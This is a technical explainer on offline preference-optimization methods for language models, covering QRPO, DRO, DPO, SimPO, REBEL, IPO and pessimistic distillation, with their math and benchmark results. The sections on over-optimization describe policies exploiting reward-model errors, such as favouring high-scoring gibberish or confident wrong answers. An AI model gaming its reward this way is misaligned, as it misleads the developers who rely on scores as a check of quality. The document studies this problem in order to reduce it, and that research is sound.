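The number of samples needed depends entirely on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\beta$. If $\sigma$ equaled $\beta$, about 170 samples would reduce the error in $\log Z$ to 0.1. But developers usually want the policy to change more than such a large $\beta$ allows, so they use a smaller one, and the number of samples needed rises steeply as $\beta$ shrinks.

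### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces each score by its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

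A response that beats or equals 90% of the reference policy's responses has a quantile of 0.9, whatever scale the oracle uses. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because by definition a tenth of them fall in the lowest tenth, and so on. The distribution is therefore the same for every prompt, and the partition function becomes a simple integral:

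$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The constant to subtract from each quantile is therefore $\beta\log Z_q$. The loss regresses the implicit reward of each response, written $\hat r_\theta$ here, on the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\big[q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, $Z_q$ is about 2,202 and $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of a response with a quantile of 0.9 by $e^{0.9/0.1}/2202$, or about 3.7. For a quantile of 0.5 the factor is about 0.07, which is a sharp cut for an average response. The maximum factor, for the best possible response, is about $1/\beta$, or 10 here. The ideal policy gives 63% of its probability to responses in the top tenth. Matrenok and colleagues compare it to a policy that samples $1/\beta+1$ responses, here 11, and returns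 the best one.

Only responses with quantiles above 0.77 should become more likely. This threshold rises to 0.95 at a $\beta$ of 0.01 and to 0.99 at 0.001. The researchers checked the prediction on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the others 0.45. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, training raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the others, but at 0.01 and below it lowered both.

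The developer estimates the quantiles before training by sampling $n$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scoring them with the oracle. A training response's estimated quantile is the fraction of these $n$ scores that its own score matches or exceeds. With ten reference responses, the estimate of a true quantile of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.095. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about 2.6. This noise is large, but far smaller than the noise in an estimate of $Z$ from the raw scores.

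More reference scores steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the reference policy. One to three reference scores were nearly enough when the responses came from a stronger model, because most of those responses scored higher than the reference policy's.

Using quantiles also loses information, because they keep the order of the scores but not the distances between them. If the reference policy writes only bad answers to a prompt, the best of them still has a quantile of 1, and so does any better response. QRPO's signal is absolute in the sense that a response doesn't have to be paired with another, but it measures quality relative to the reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training once the model is clearly better than it.

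They also show that one can apply a further function $f$ to the quantile and still compute the partition function, as the integral of $e^{f(t)/\beta}$ from 0 to 1. One such function gives the rewards a normal distribution. In early tests, taking the logarithm of the quantile worked slightly worse than using the quantile itself. When the reward comes from a program that returns only 1 or 0, the quantiles are not evenly spread, so the formula for $Z_q$ fails. One can instead count how often each score occurs and compute the sum directly, but the researchers left testing this to future work.

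### Learning or approximating the partition function

A rival method learns the missing term. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which comes from Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, adds a second network $V$ that sees only the prompt, and trains both networks on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

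If the data cover every response that the reference policy can give, the only solution is the ideal policy and $V=\beta\log Z$. DRO keeps the original rewards and can learn from data such as a single answer with a user's thumbs-up. But with one response per prompt, a flexible enough $V$ could memorize every score, which would bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO therefore depends on $V$ generalizing across prompts.

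Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, DRO beat Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, in 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. KTO was trained only on good or bad marks derived from the same scores, so DRO's richer signal may explain part of its lead. DRO also needed a separate network for $V$. In a shorter training run, sharing one network between the policy and $V$ lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%. Richemond and colleagues did not compare DRO with DPO, and Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments, partly because there was no public code.

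Moonshot used a cruder method to train Kimi K1.5 and K2 online, replacing $\beta\log Z$ with the average reward of the sampled responses. The two are close only when $\beta$ is large. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the average reward is 0.2 but $\beta\log Z$ is 0.84. Using the average reward then sets a target of multiplying the probability of each correct solution by almost 3,000, which is impossible because correct solutions already have a combined probability of 0.2.

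Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that the regression's solution maximizes the usual objective with an extra penalty on large changes in probability. In the example, an ideal update would raise the chance of a correct solution from 0.2 to 0.9998, while the Kimi update raises it to about 0.91. The smaller update makes the method less sensitive to errors from small samples, and in experiments on mathematics it was more stable than GRPO and performed better.

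### Four methods with the same oracle

Matrenok and colleagues compared the signals by training models with four methods, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the oracle. DPO and SimPO used labels showing which response ArmoRM scored higher. The offline form of REBEL used score gaps, and QRPO used quantiles.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) is a variant of DPO without a reference policy. In place of the implicit reward it uses the average log-probability per token times $\beta$, and it asks the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin $\gamma$:

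$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Dividing by $|y|$, the number of tokens in a response, is meant to stop the policy from gaining reward through length alone.

The researchers started from two models trained on written examples, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and used two sets of prompts. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts, with responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either starting model. UltraFeedback has about 61,000, with responses of mixed quality from many models.

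For each model and dataset, the researchers tried six kinds of training data. The responses came from the dataset, from the best and worst of six samples by the starting model, or from a random pair of those samples. The researchers used each source both with and without first training the model to imitate the dataset's preferred responses. For each kind of data, they tried nine settings, combining three learning rates with three values of $\beta$. Across the models and datasets, this produced 216 chat models per method, and nine more for a programming task brought the total to 225. The researchers chose the best model on one half of the held-out prompts and measured its ArmoRM scores on the other half.

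GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's original labels, but the DPO and SimPO models that the researchers selected were all trained on ArmoRM's labels. The table gives their percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against a version of GPT-4. The main figures are corrected for answer length, and the uncorrected figures are in parentheses.

| Method | Signal | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
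|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 18.1 (10.8) | 18.1 (10.8) | 27.6 (21.6) | 27.2 (21.4) |
| DPO | Label | 47.7 (53.7) | 39.4 (34.3) | 42.1 (49.8) | 38.8 (39.0) |
| SimPO | Label | 49.2 (49.6) | 47.0 (39.2) | 44.0 (49.9) | 38.8 (34.8) |
| REBEL | Score gap | 46.3 (45.5) | 39.5 (37.8) | 40.7 (46.5) | 31.5 (35.5) |
| QRPO | Quantile | 50.6 (56.5) | 49.8 (65.6) | 44.4 (46.6) | 38.8 (36.7) |

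More information in the signal did not always improve results. REBEL's signal carries more information than DPO's, and QRPO's carries the most, but the methods did not consistently rank in that order. QRPO led clearly on Llama. On Mistral, it beat SimPO by 0.4 points on one dataset and tied with SimPO and DPO on the other. Without the length correction, it fell behind DPO on both Mistral datasets. Although REBEL had the exact score gaps, it trailed DPO in three of the four columns and led by 0.1 points in the fourth. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA had also found that offline regression on score gaps did worse than DPO.

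In all four columns, a policy trained only on labels had the highest average ArmoRM score before length correction. This was SimPO on Llama and DPO on Mistral. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1976 for SimPO against 0.1972 for QRPO on Magpie-Air. After length correction, QRPO led on Llama but still not on Mistral.

QRPO's success also owes less to fine-grained scores than its description suggests. The Magpie-Air experiments used only one response from the reference policy per prompt, so each estimated quantile was either 1 or 0. In effect, QRPO learned from a win-or-loss label that compared the training response with that one reference response. The best QRPO models on this dataset had a $\beta$ of 0.0003, which puts the target implicit reward at 0.002 for a winner and −0.998 for a loser. At the start of training, the loss therefore pushes losers down about 400 times as hard as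 it pushes winners up.

Matrenok and colleagues call this regime aggressive. It relies on the network to shift the freed probability toward better responses, and in their runs a sharp decline often followed fast early progress. They consider it unsuitable for training a general-purpose model on many tasks and instead recommend repeated rounds with a larger $\beta$ and fresh responses for that purpose.

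Two limits of the design make the cause of QRPO's lead uncertain. QRPO differs from REBEL because it uses single responses and replaces scores with quantiles. The researchers did not try REBEL on differences between quantiles, which would have separated the effects of these two changes. They also trained each configuration only once. Their error margins come from repeatedly sampling the same trained model, so they do not show how much a second training run would have changed the results.

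### Programming problems

Absolute scores should help most in programming, where the share of tests a solution passes has a clear meaning. A pair of solutions that pass 10% and 0% of the tests gets the same preference label as a pair that pass 100% and 0%. The researchers used about 2,600 LeetCode problems and scored each solution by the share of up to 100 tests that it passed. The Llama model wrote 20 solutions per problem, and the researchers arranged these into ten random pairs. All 20 also served as reference responses for QRPO, so its quantiles were much finer than in the chat experiments.

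| Training | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO scored highest, but DPO, which used only labels, beat REBEL by 4 points. SimPO, a strong method for chat, barely improved on the starting model. QRPO's lead over DPO is fragile because the final test had only about 110 problems. On a similar number of problems that the researchers used to choose settings, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%.

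### Length bias

Policies trained on preferences often learn to favor longer answers. The developers of ArmoRM trained it to resist this bias, so experiments with it can test whether that resistance is lost when its scores are converted to labels. For the best Llama models on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues compared the implicit reward of each new answer with its length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but there was little or no such trend under REBEL and QRPO. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its implicit reward was just as biased toward length.

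The researchers suspect that the labels discard what made ArmoRM robust. This is plausible, because when a longer answer wins narrowly, its label counts as much as a clear winner's, whereas its score gap is close to zero. REBEL's score gaps were enough on this measure, and QRPO's quantiles offered no obvious further benefit.

A model may still write long answers even if its implicit reward is only weakly linked to length. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model trained with QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, which suggests that its answers were long. The same correction raised DPO's win rate on that data from 34.3% to 39.4%. The researchers found that ArmoRM still favored length on text unlike its training data.

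### Evidence from the Apertus models

The closest thing to a replication comes from Apertus, a family of open Swiss models. Its developers aligned the first version with a form of QRPO that adjusts for length (*Apertus*, 2025). In their tests, QRPO and DPO performed similarly at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO performed better at 70 billion. The result extends QRPO to a much larger model, but it is not clearly independent because the Swiss AI Initiative supported both QRPO and Apertus.

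*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a return to labels in the next version, which was aligned using DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt. The 8B model trained online, and the 70B model trained first offline and then online. The change does not show that DPO was the better loss, because the two versions were not a controlled comparison. But the developers attribute the gain to the gap in quality between the two responses, not to how good either one is, which is the opposite of the argument for absolute scores.

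Their view resembles the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a policy can learn from pairs in which a stronger model wrote the preferred response and a weaker one wrote the other. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adds that if all the preferred responses come from one model and all the others from a second, any habit that distinguishes the two models, such as a way of formatting answers, also predicts the label. The policy may then learn the habit, even if the preferred response is better in every pair.

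## Overfitting to labels and overfitting to the oracle

A small number of labels often makes a preference look more certain than it is. In the sky example, each annotator prefers A with probability 0.73. If three annotators label the pair, all three choose A 39% of the time and all three choose B 2% of the time, so they agree by chance 41% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous.

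When every label favors A, the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the policy margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so no finite margin minimizes it. If one of the three annotators had chosen B, the loss would have been smallest at a margin of $\log 2$, or 0.69, where A has a probability of 0.80.

Changing $\beta$ does not solve the problem. According to Fisch and colleagues, it can make training approach the degenerate solution more slowly, but does not change that solution. The approach is slow in any case, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If training could adjust the margin freely, each additional unit of margin would multiply the total number of steps required by about 2.7.

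Reward distillation stops changing the margin between two responses once it matches the difference in their reward scores. If a reward model scores A 1.2 higher than B, the margin settles at 1.2 and A's probability at 0.92, slightly above the ideal 0.88.

The reward model's scores would also diverge if it had a free parameter for every response, because it learns from the same labels with the same logistic loss. They stay finite because developers stop training early, usually after one pass through the data, and because a network tends to give similar responses similar scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts an argument by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that removing the learned reward function removes an important source of regularization, so DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same response. With a separate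 reward model, a developer can stop training it when its accuracy on held-out preferences peaks, and then fit the policy to its scores. DPO combines these steps in one training run, so the developer can choose only one stopping point.

Collecting more labels per pair makes unanimous agreement by chance rarer, but some preferences really are unanimous. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data, the logistic loss is smallest when the margin equals the logarithm of the preference odds. If everyone prefers a correct sum to an incorrect one, those odds are infinite, and so is the best margin. Real annotators may agree this completely, although the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards assumes they never do.

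### Why preferred responses can become less likely

The margin can grow while both responses lose probability, so training toward an infinite margin can make the policy less likely to give the better answer as well as the worse one.

Fisch and colleagues prove an extreme case of this overfitting. They assume that the preference pairs are disjoint, so no response appears in more than one pair, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Then, for any positive $\beta$, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss (Proposition 1). This is because training can set each margin independently when the pairs are disjoint, and each pair's loss approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity.

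Corollary 1 describes these minima, assuming that the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy minimizes the loss if and only if it gives no probability to the rejected responses and some probability to every preferred one. Such a policy can give the preferred responses very little probability and put nearly all of it on responses that never appeared in the data.

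In the sky example, suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to A, B and the nonsensical answer C. A policy that answers A with probability 0.88 and B with probability 0.12 has a margin of 1 and a DPO loss of 0.31 on a label for A. Another policy answers A one time in a million, B one time in a trillion, and C otherwise. Its margin is 6.9 and its loss is 0.001, so it is far better by the DPO loss.

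No real network has a separate parameter for each response. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is still fairly realistic, since datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters. But shared parameters tie the probabilities of similar responses together, and the proof does not account for this.

Probability can also move to responses outside the data when the best margin is finite. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example with two contradictory labels, one favoring each response in a pair. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the best margin is 0. A policy can achieve this by giving each response a probability of 0.5, or by giving almost all of its probability to a third response and splitting the rest equally between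 the two. They also trained small recurrent networks on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a method that stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1) all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the sequences in the data fell.

Reward distillation has the same weakness when the data leave some responses out. Fisch and colleagues prove that the rejected response has a nonzero optimal probability under distillation, but they hold the preferred response's probability fixed in the proof, so the result does not rule out both probabilities falling. However, distillation removes the incentive to keep widening the margin after it reaches the target.

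### An example with a bag-of-words model

Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model to show where the lost probability can go. This very simple language model chooses each word independently, according to that word's fixed weight. Suppose its vocabulary has four words, all starting with equal weights, and it writes three words at a time. The preferred response is "blue light scatters" and the other is "blue light bends".

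The words "blue" and "light" appear in both responses, so their effects on the DPO gradient cancel. Each step raises the weight of "scatters" and lowers that of "bends" by the same amount. Raising the weight of "scatters" makes it more likely in every position, including those where the preferred response has "blue" and "light". With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

| Policy margin | "blue light scatters" | "blue light bends" | "scatters scatters scatters" |
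|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.0005% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.004% | Almost 0 | 96% |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first and then falls almost to zero. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that, for responses of equal length, an upper bound on this probability never rises during training, and the preferred response becomes less likely relative to one that only repeats the word with the largest surplus. The decline is faster when the preferred and rejected responses are more alike.

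A finite target helps here only if it is small compared with $\beta$. When distilling a score gap of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.5, training stops at the second row. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same gap requires the weights in the last row, so distillation also ends with "scatters scatters scatters". A real language model can avoid this outcome because it chooses each word based on the previous ones, but the example shows that a finite target alone does not guarantee sensible text.

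A fall in the probability of the preferred responses is not always a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually first train the reference policy to imitate those responses. The average implicit reward of the preferred responses is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence between the reference policy and the trained one, so it has to fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, the policy's responses improved as the preferred responses began to lose probability on average, and got worse only once the loss was large.

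### Early stopping and fixed targets

Stopping DPO early keeps every margin finite, but the same stopping point applies to all pairs. Fisch and colleagues note that pairs of similar responses may already be degenerating while more distinct pairs are still underfitted.

It is also hard to tell when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was much use for predicting the quality of the policy's responses, and for models of the same size they found no discernible relationship. A developer therefore has to generate responses during training and have a person or a model judge them, which removes some of DPO's simplicity.

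IPO solves the problem of infinite margins by regressing every margin on the same target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But the IPO loss still doesn't determine the probability of responses outside the data.

With IPO, adding a label that prefers one response to another can also shrink the preferred response's lead. Suppose annotators prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$, and the reference policy treats all three responses equally. Let $T$ be IPO's target for the difference between two log-ratios. Training can satisfy both labels exactly, which puts $y_3$ ahead of $y_1$ by $2T$. A third label preferring $y_3$ to $y_1$ should only increase confidence in $y_3$, but this pair also has a target of $T$. The best compromise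 puts neighboring responses $0.67T$ apart, so the lead of $y_3$ over $y_1$ shrinks to $1.33T$. With $T$ at 1, the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ drop from 7.4 to 3.8.

Fisch and colleagues prove that for a chain of $n$ responses, adding all the implied comparisons reduces the lead of the best response over the worst from $(n-1)T$ to $2(n-1)T/n$. With ten responses, the lead falls from $9T$ to $1.8T$.

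The smaller lead is the correct one under IPO's own objective. Against a random response from the three, with ties counting half, $y_3$ has a win rate of 5/6 and $y_1$ of 1/6, which corresponds to a lead of $1.33T$. Training on only the chain of two comparisons made the lead too large. IPO's result thus depends on which pairs have labels, even when the missing labels are predictable. Distillation avoids this problem because the score gap between $y_3$ and $y_1$ is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the extra comparison changes nothing.

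### Measurements of over-optimization

A policy that fits an oracle exactly also fits its mistakes. Suppose an oracle correctly scores answers A and B at 1 and 0, but gives a 2 to D, a long, confident, wrong answer whose true reward is −1. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, its average true reward is 0. Perfect distillation with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises D's probability to 0.87 and lowers the average true reward to −0.75. With $\beta$ at 2, the average falls only to −0.20, but the policy also learns less from the correct scores.

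Over-optimization occurs when a policy's learned reward keeps rising but its true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimized against these proxies.

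They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gains in gold score followed the formulas

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and the reinforcement learning gain at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

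Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training a proxy on the same labels four times did not help. A KL penalty during PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. When $\beta$ was low, most runs peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the smallest model was the most prone. Gao's formula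 for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

Newer models show the same problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Adding a loss that rewards the policy for imitating preferred responses did not prevent the decline. Of the existing remedies they tried, only $\chi$PO prevented it, by adding a stricter divergence penalty.

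### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

These experiments show that the policy should stop somewhere, but not how the stopping point depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in average true reward:

$$\text{gain}\le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of labeled comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given response is a relevant answer to a prompt. Until $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, it limits the gain, and more divergence permits more gain. Beyond that point the number of comparisons limits the gain, and further divergence only risks over-optimization. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles $\log M$, which justifies only about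 twice the divergence and allows only about 40% more gain.

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so labels provide no information about responses that nobody compared. Real reward models generalize to new responses, so the formula needs experimental support. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart. Growth proportional to $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%.

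The researchers did not train any policies. In one procedure, they reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy by the exponential of the proxy's score. The reweighted distribution is the policy that perfect distillation from the proxy would produce on those responses, so the limit should apply to distillation as well as to reinforcement learning.

### Offline regression and online search

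But perfect distillation and actual offline distillation can differ a great deal. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is gibberish, and that the oracle scores gibberish 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of gibberish by about 22,000, so it writes gibberish 69% of the time.

An online method can find this policy. It samples many responses during training and eventually produces gibberish that gets a high score. Training then makes gibberish more likely, so the method samples it more often and reinforces the error. An offline dataset of 60,000 responses would contain only about six such cases. A policy trained on that dataset would learn the error on those prompts, and on others only as far as the network generalizes from them. A policy that matched the oracle everywhere would also match its worst errors, so incomplete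 coverage gives some protection here, even though it violates a premise of Theorem 1.

But gaps in the data are also a risk. If an online policy drifts toward nonsense and the oracle scores it correctly, the low score pushes the policy back. Nothing corrects an offline policy this way, because its new responses are never scored. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization in reinforcement learning largely to a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses, and over-optimization in DPO to a loss that doesn't constrain such responses.

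The distillation loss shows why the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weak offline. With $g$ as the score gap and $m$ as the policy margin, the loss for a pair is

$$(g-m)^2=g^2-2gm+m^2$$

The middle term rewards the policy for following the oracle, and $m^2$ restrains it. If the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of $m^2$ is proportional to that of the KL penalty, so the restraint works as intended. If they come from the reference policy instead, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the gradient of $m^2$ has two parts. One pulls the probabilities of the training responses back toward their reference values. The other lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The two parts balance whenever all the training responses have the same log-ratio, even a very low one, so the penalty does little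 to bring back probability that the policy has moved to other responses.

Nguyen and colleagues propose importance sampling as a remedy. They multiply each pair's loss by the ratio of the policy's probability of both responses to the reference policy's, capped to prevent extreme values. This weights the offline data as if they came from the current policy. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted version of DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. It also avoided the later decline in the summary experiment. The researchers attribute this partly to automatic early stopping: as the training responses become unlikely under the policy, their weights approach zero and the updates shrink. This keeps the policy from drifting further but adds no information about responses outside the data.

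Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that any penalty based on token probabilities is crude. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean almost the same thing but share no words, whereas "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter but means something different. They add a penalty on differences between the two models' internal representations of the training responses, which consistently improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0. This penalty uses the same stored responses, so it does not score new ones either.

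### Pessimism about the reward

Another way to guard against an oracle's errors is to admit that several reward models could be right. Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. Fisch and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal S}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

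where $\mathcal S$ is the set of plausible reward models. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward matters because two models can rank all responses identically but differ by a constant, and only gains over the reference are comparable.

In the sky example, suppose one reward model scores A higher than B by 1 and another by only 0.4. A policy that favors A gains less under the second model, so the pessimistic solution is the ideal policy for a gap of 0.4, which answers A with probability 0.69 instead of 0.88. If the second model scored B higher, the pessimistic policy would stay at the reference, because any move away from equal probabilities would lose reward under one of the models.

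Theorem 2 in the paper turns this objective into one that works offline. It states that the solution is the ideal policy for one of the reward models in $\mathcal S$, namely the one whose ideal policy is closest to the reference, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The proof first swaps the maximum and the minimum, so that each reward model $r$ gets its own ideal policy $\pi_r$. Writing $r$ as $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant then gives

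$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_r)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_r)$$

The least favorable reward model is the one that makes this smallest.

The swap is valid if $\mathcal S$ contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose $\mathcal S$ contains only two reward models, one that scores A higher by 1 and one that scores B higher by 0.2. The theorem selects the ideal policy for the second model, which answers B 60% of the time. Under the first model, that policy is worse than the reference policy, so the reference policy is the better worst-case choice. Adding all the weighted averages fixes this, because one of them gives both answers the same score and its ideal policy is the reference policy.

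### The forward KL term

The divergence in Theorem 2 is the forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses. The standard objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses. The two differ most when the trained policy stops producing a response that the reference policy often produces. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and the trained policy always answers A, the reverse KL is only 0.69 but the forward KL is infinite.

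For training, Fisch and colleagues replace the strict requirement that the policy match one of the reward models with a penalty:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{distill}}(r,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

In practice, the method selects the best-matching reward model separately for each small batch of examples. Since the reference policy is frozen, minimizing the forward KL amounts to training the policy to imitate the reference policy's responses. A developer can generate those responses in advance, so the method still works offline.

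The penalty has a pessimistic interpretation even with a single oracle. Fisch and colleagues show that the solution is the same as if $\mathcal S$ contained every reward model whose score gaps are close enough to the oracle's on average. A larger $\gamma$ allows a larger set, but the developer does not choose the set's size directly, because it depends on the solution that a given $\gamma$ produces. With a score gap of 1 in the two-answer example and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the margin settles at 0.83 instead of 1, and A's probability settles at 0.84.

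Pessimistic DPO adds the same term to the DPO loss. The plausible reward models are then those that fit the labels almost as well as the best one. Once a margin is large, increasing it barely improves the DPO loss but adds steadily to the penalty. With unanimous labels for A and $\gamma$ at 0.1, the margin stops growing at about 2.2. This optimum, like IPO's, is about the same for every such pair, but the loss rises less steeply around it than IPO's does. In a synthetic test with three responses, adding the implied comparison made no visible difference to pessimistic DPO.

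The forward KL also addresses the weakness that remains with finite targets. The earlier policy that answers A once in a million times and otherwise writes almost only the nonsensical answer C has a forward KL of 12.7, because it almost never gives two answers that the reference gives a third of the time each. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the penalty is 1.27, far more than the policy's small DPO loss. In language model experiments, Fisch and colleagues found that the term slowed the fall in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, even though they computed it on other responses. Nguyen's added imitation loss failed, which suggests that related penalties are not always enough when $\beta$ is very low, though that loss covered only preferred responses.

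### Choosing the set of reward models

A small set of reward models may not contain a good approximation of the true reward, but in a very large set, at least one model will score any given change to the policy as worse, which keeps the policy at the reference. Fisch and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest set that includes a reasonable approximation, but verifying that a set includes one requires knowing the true reward.

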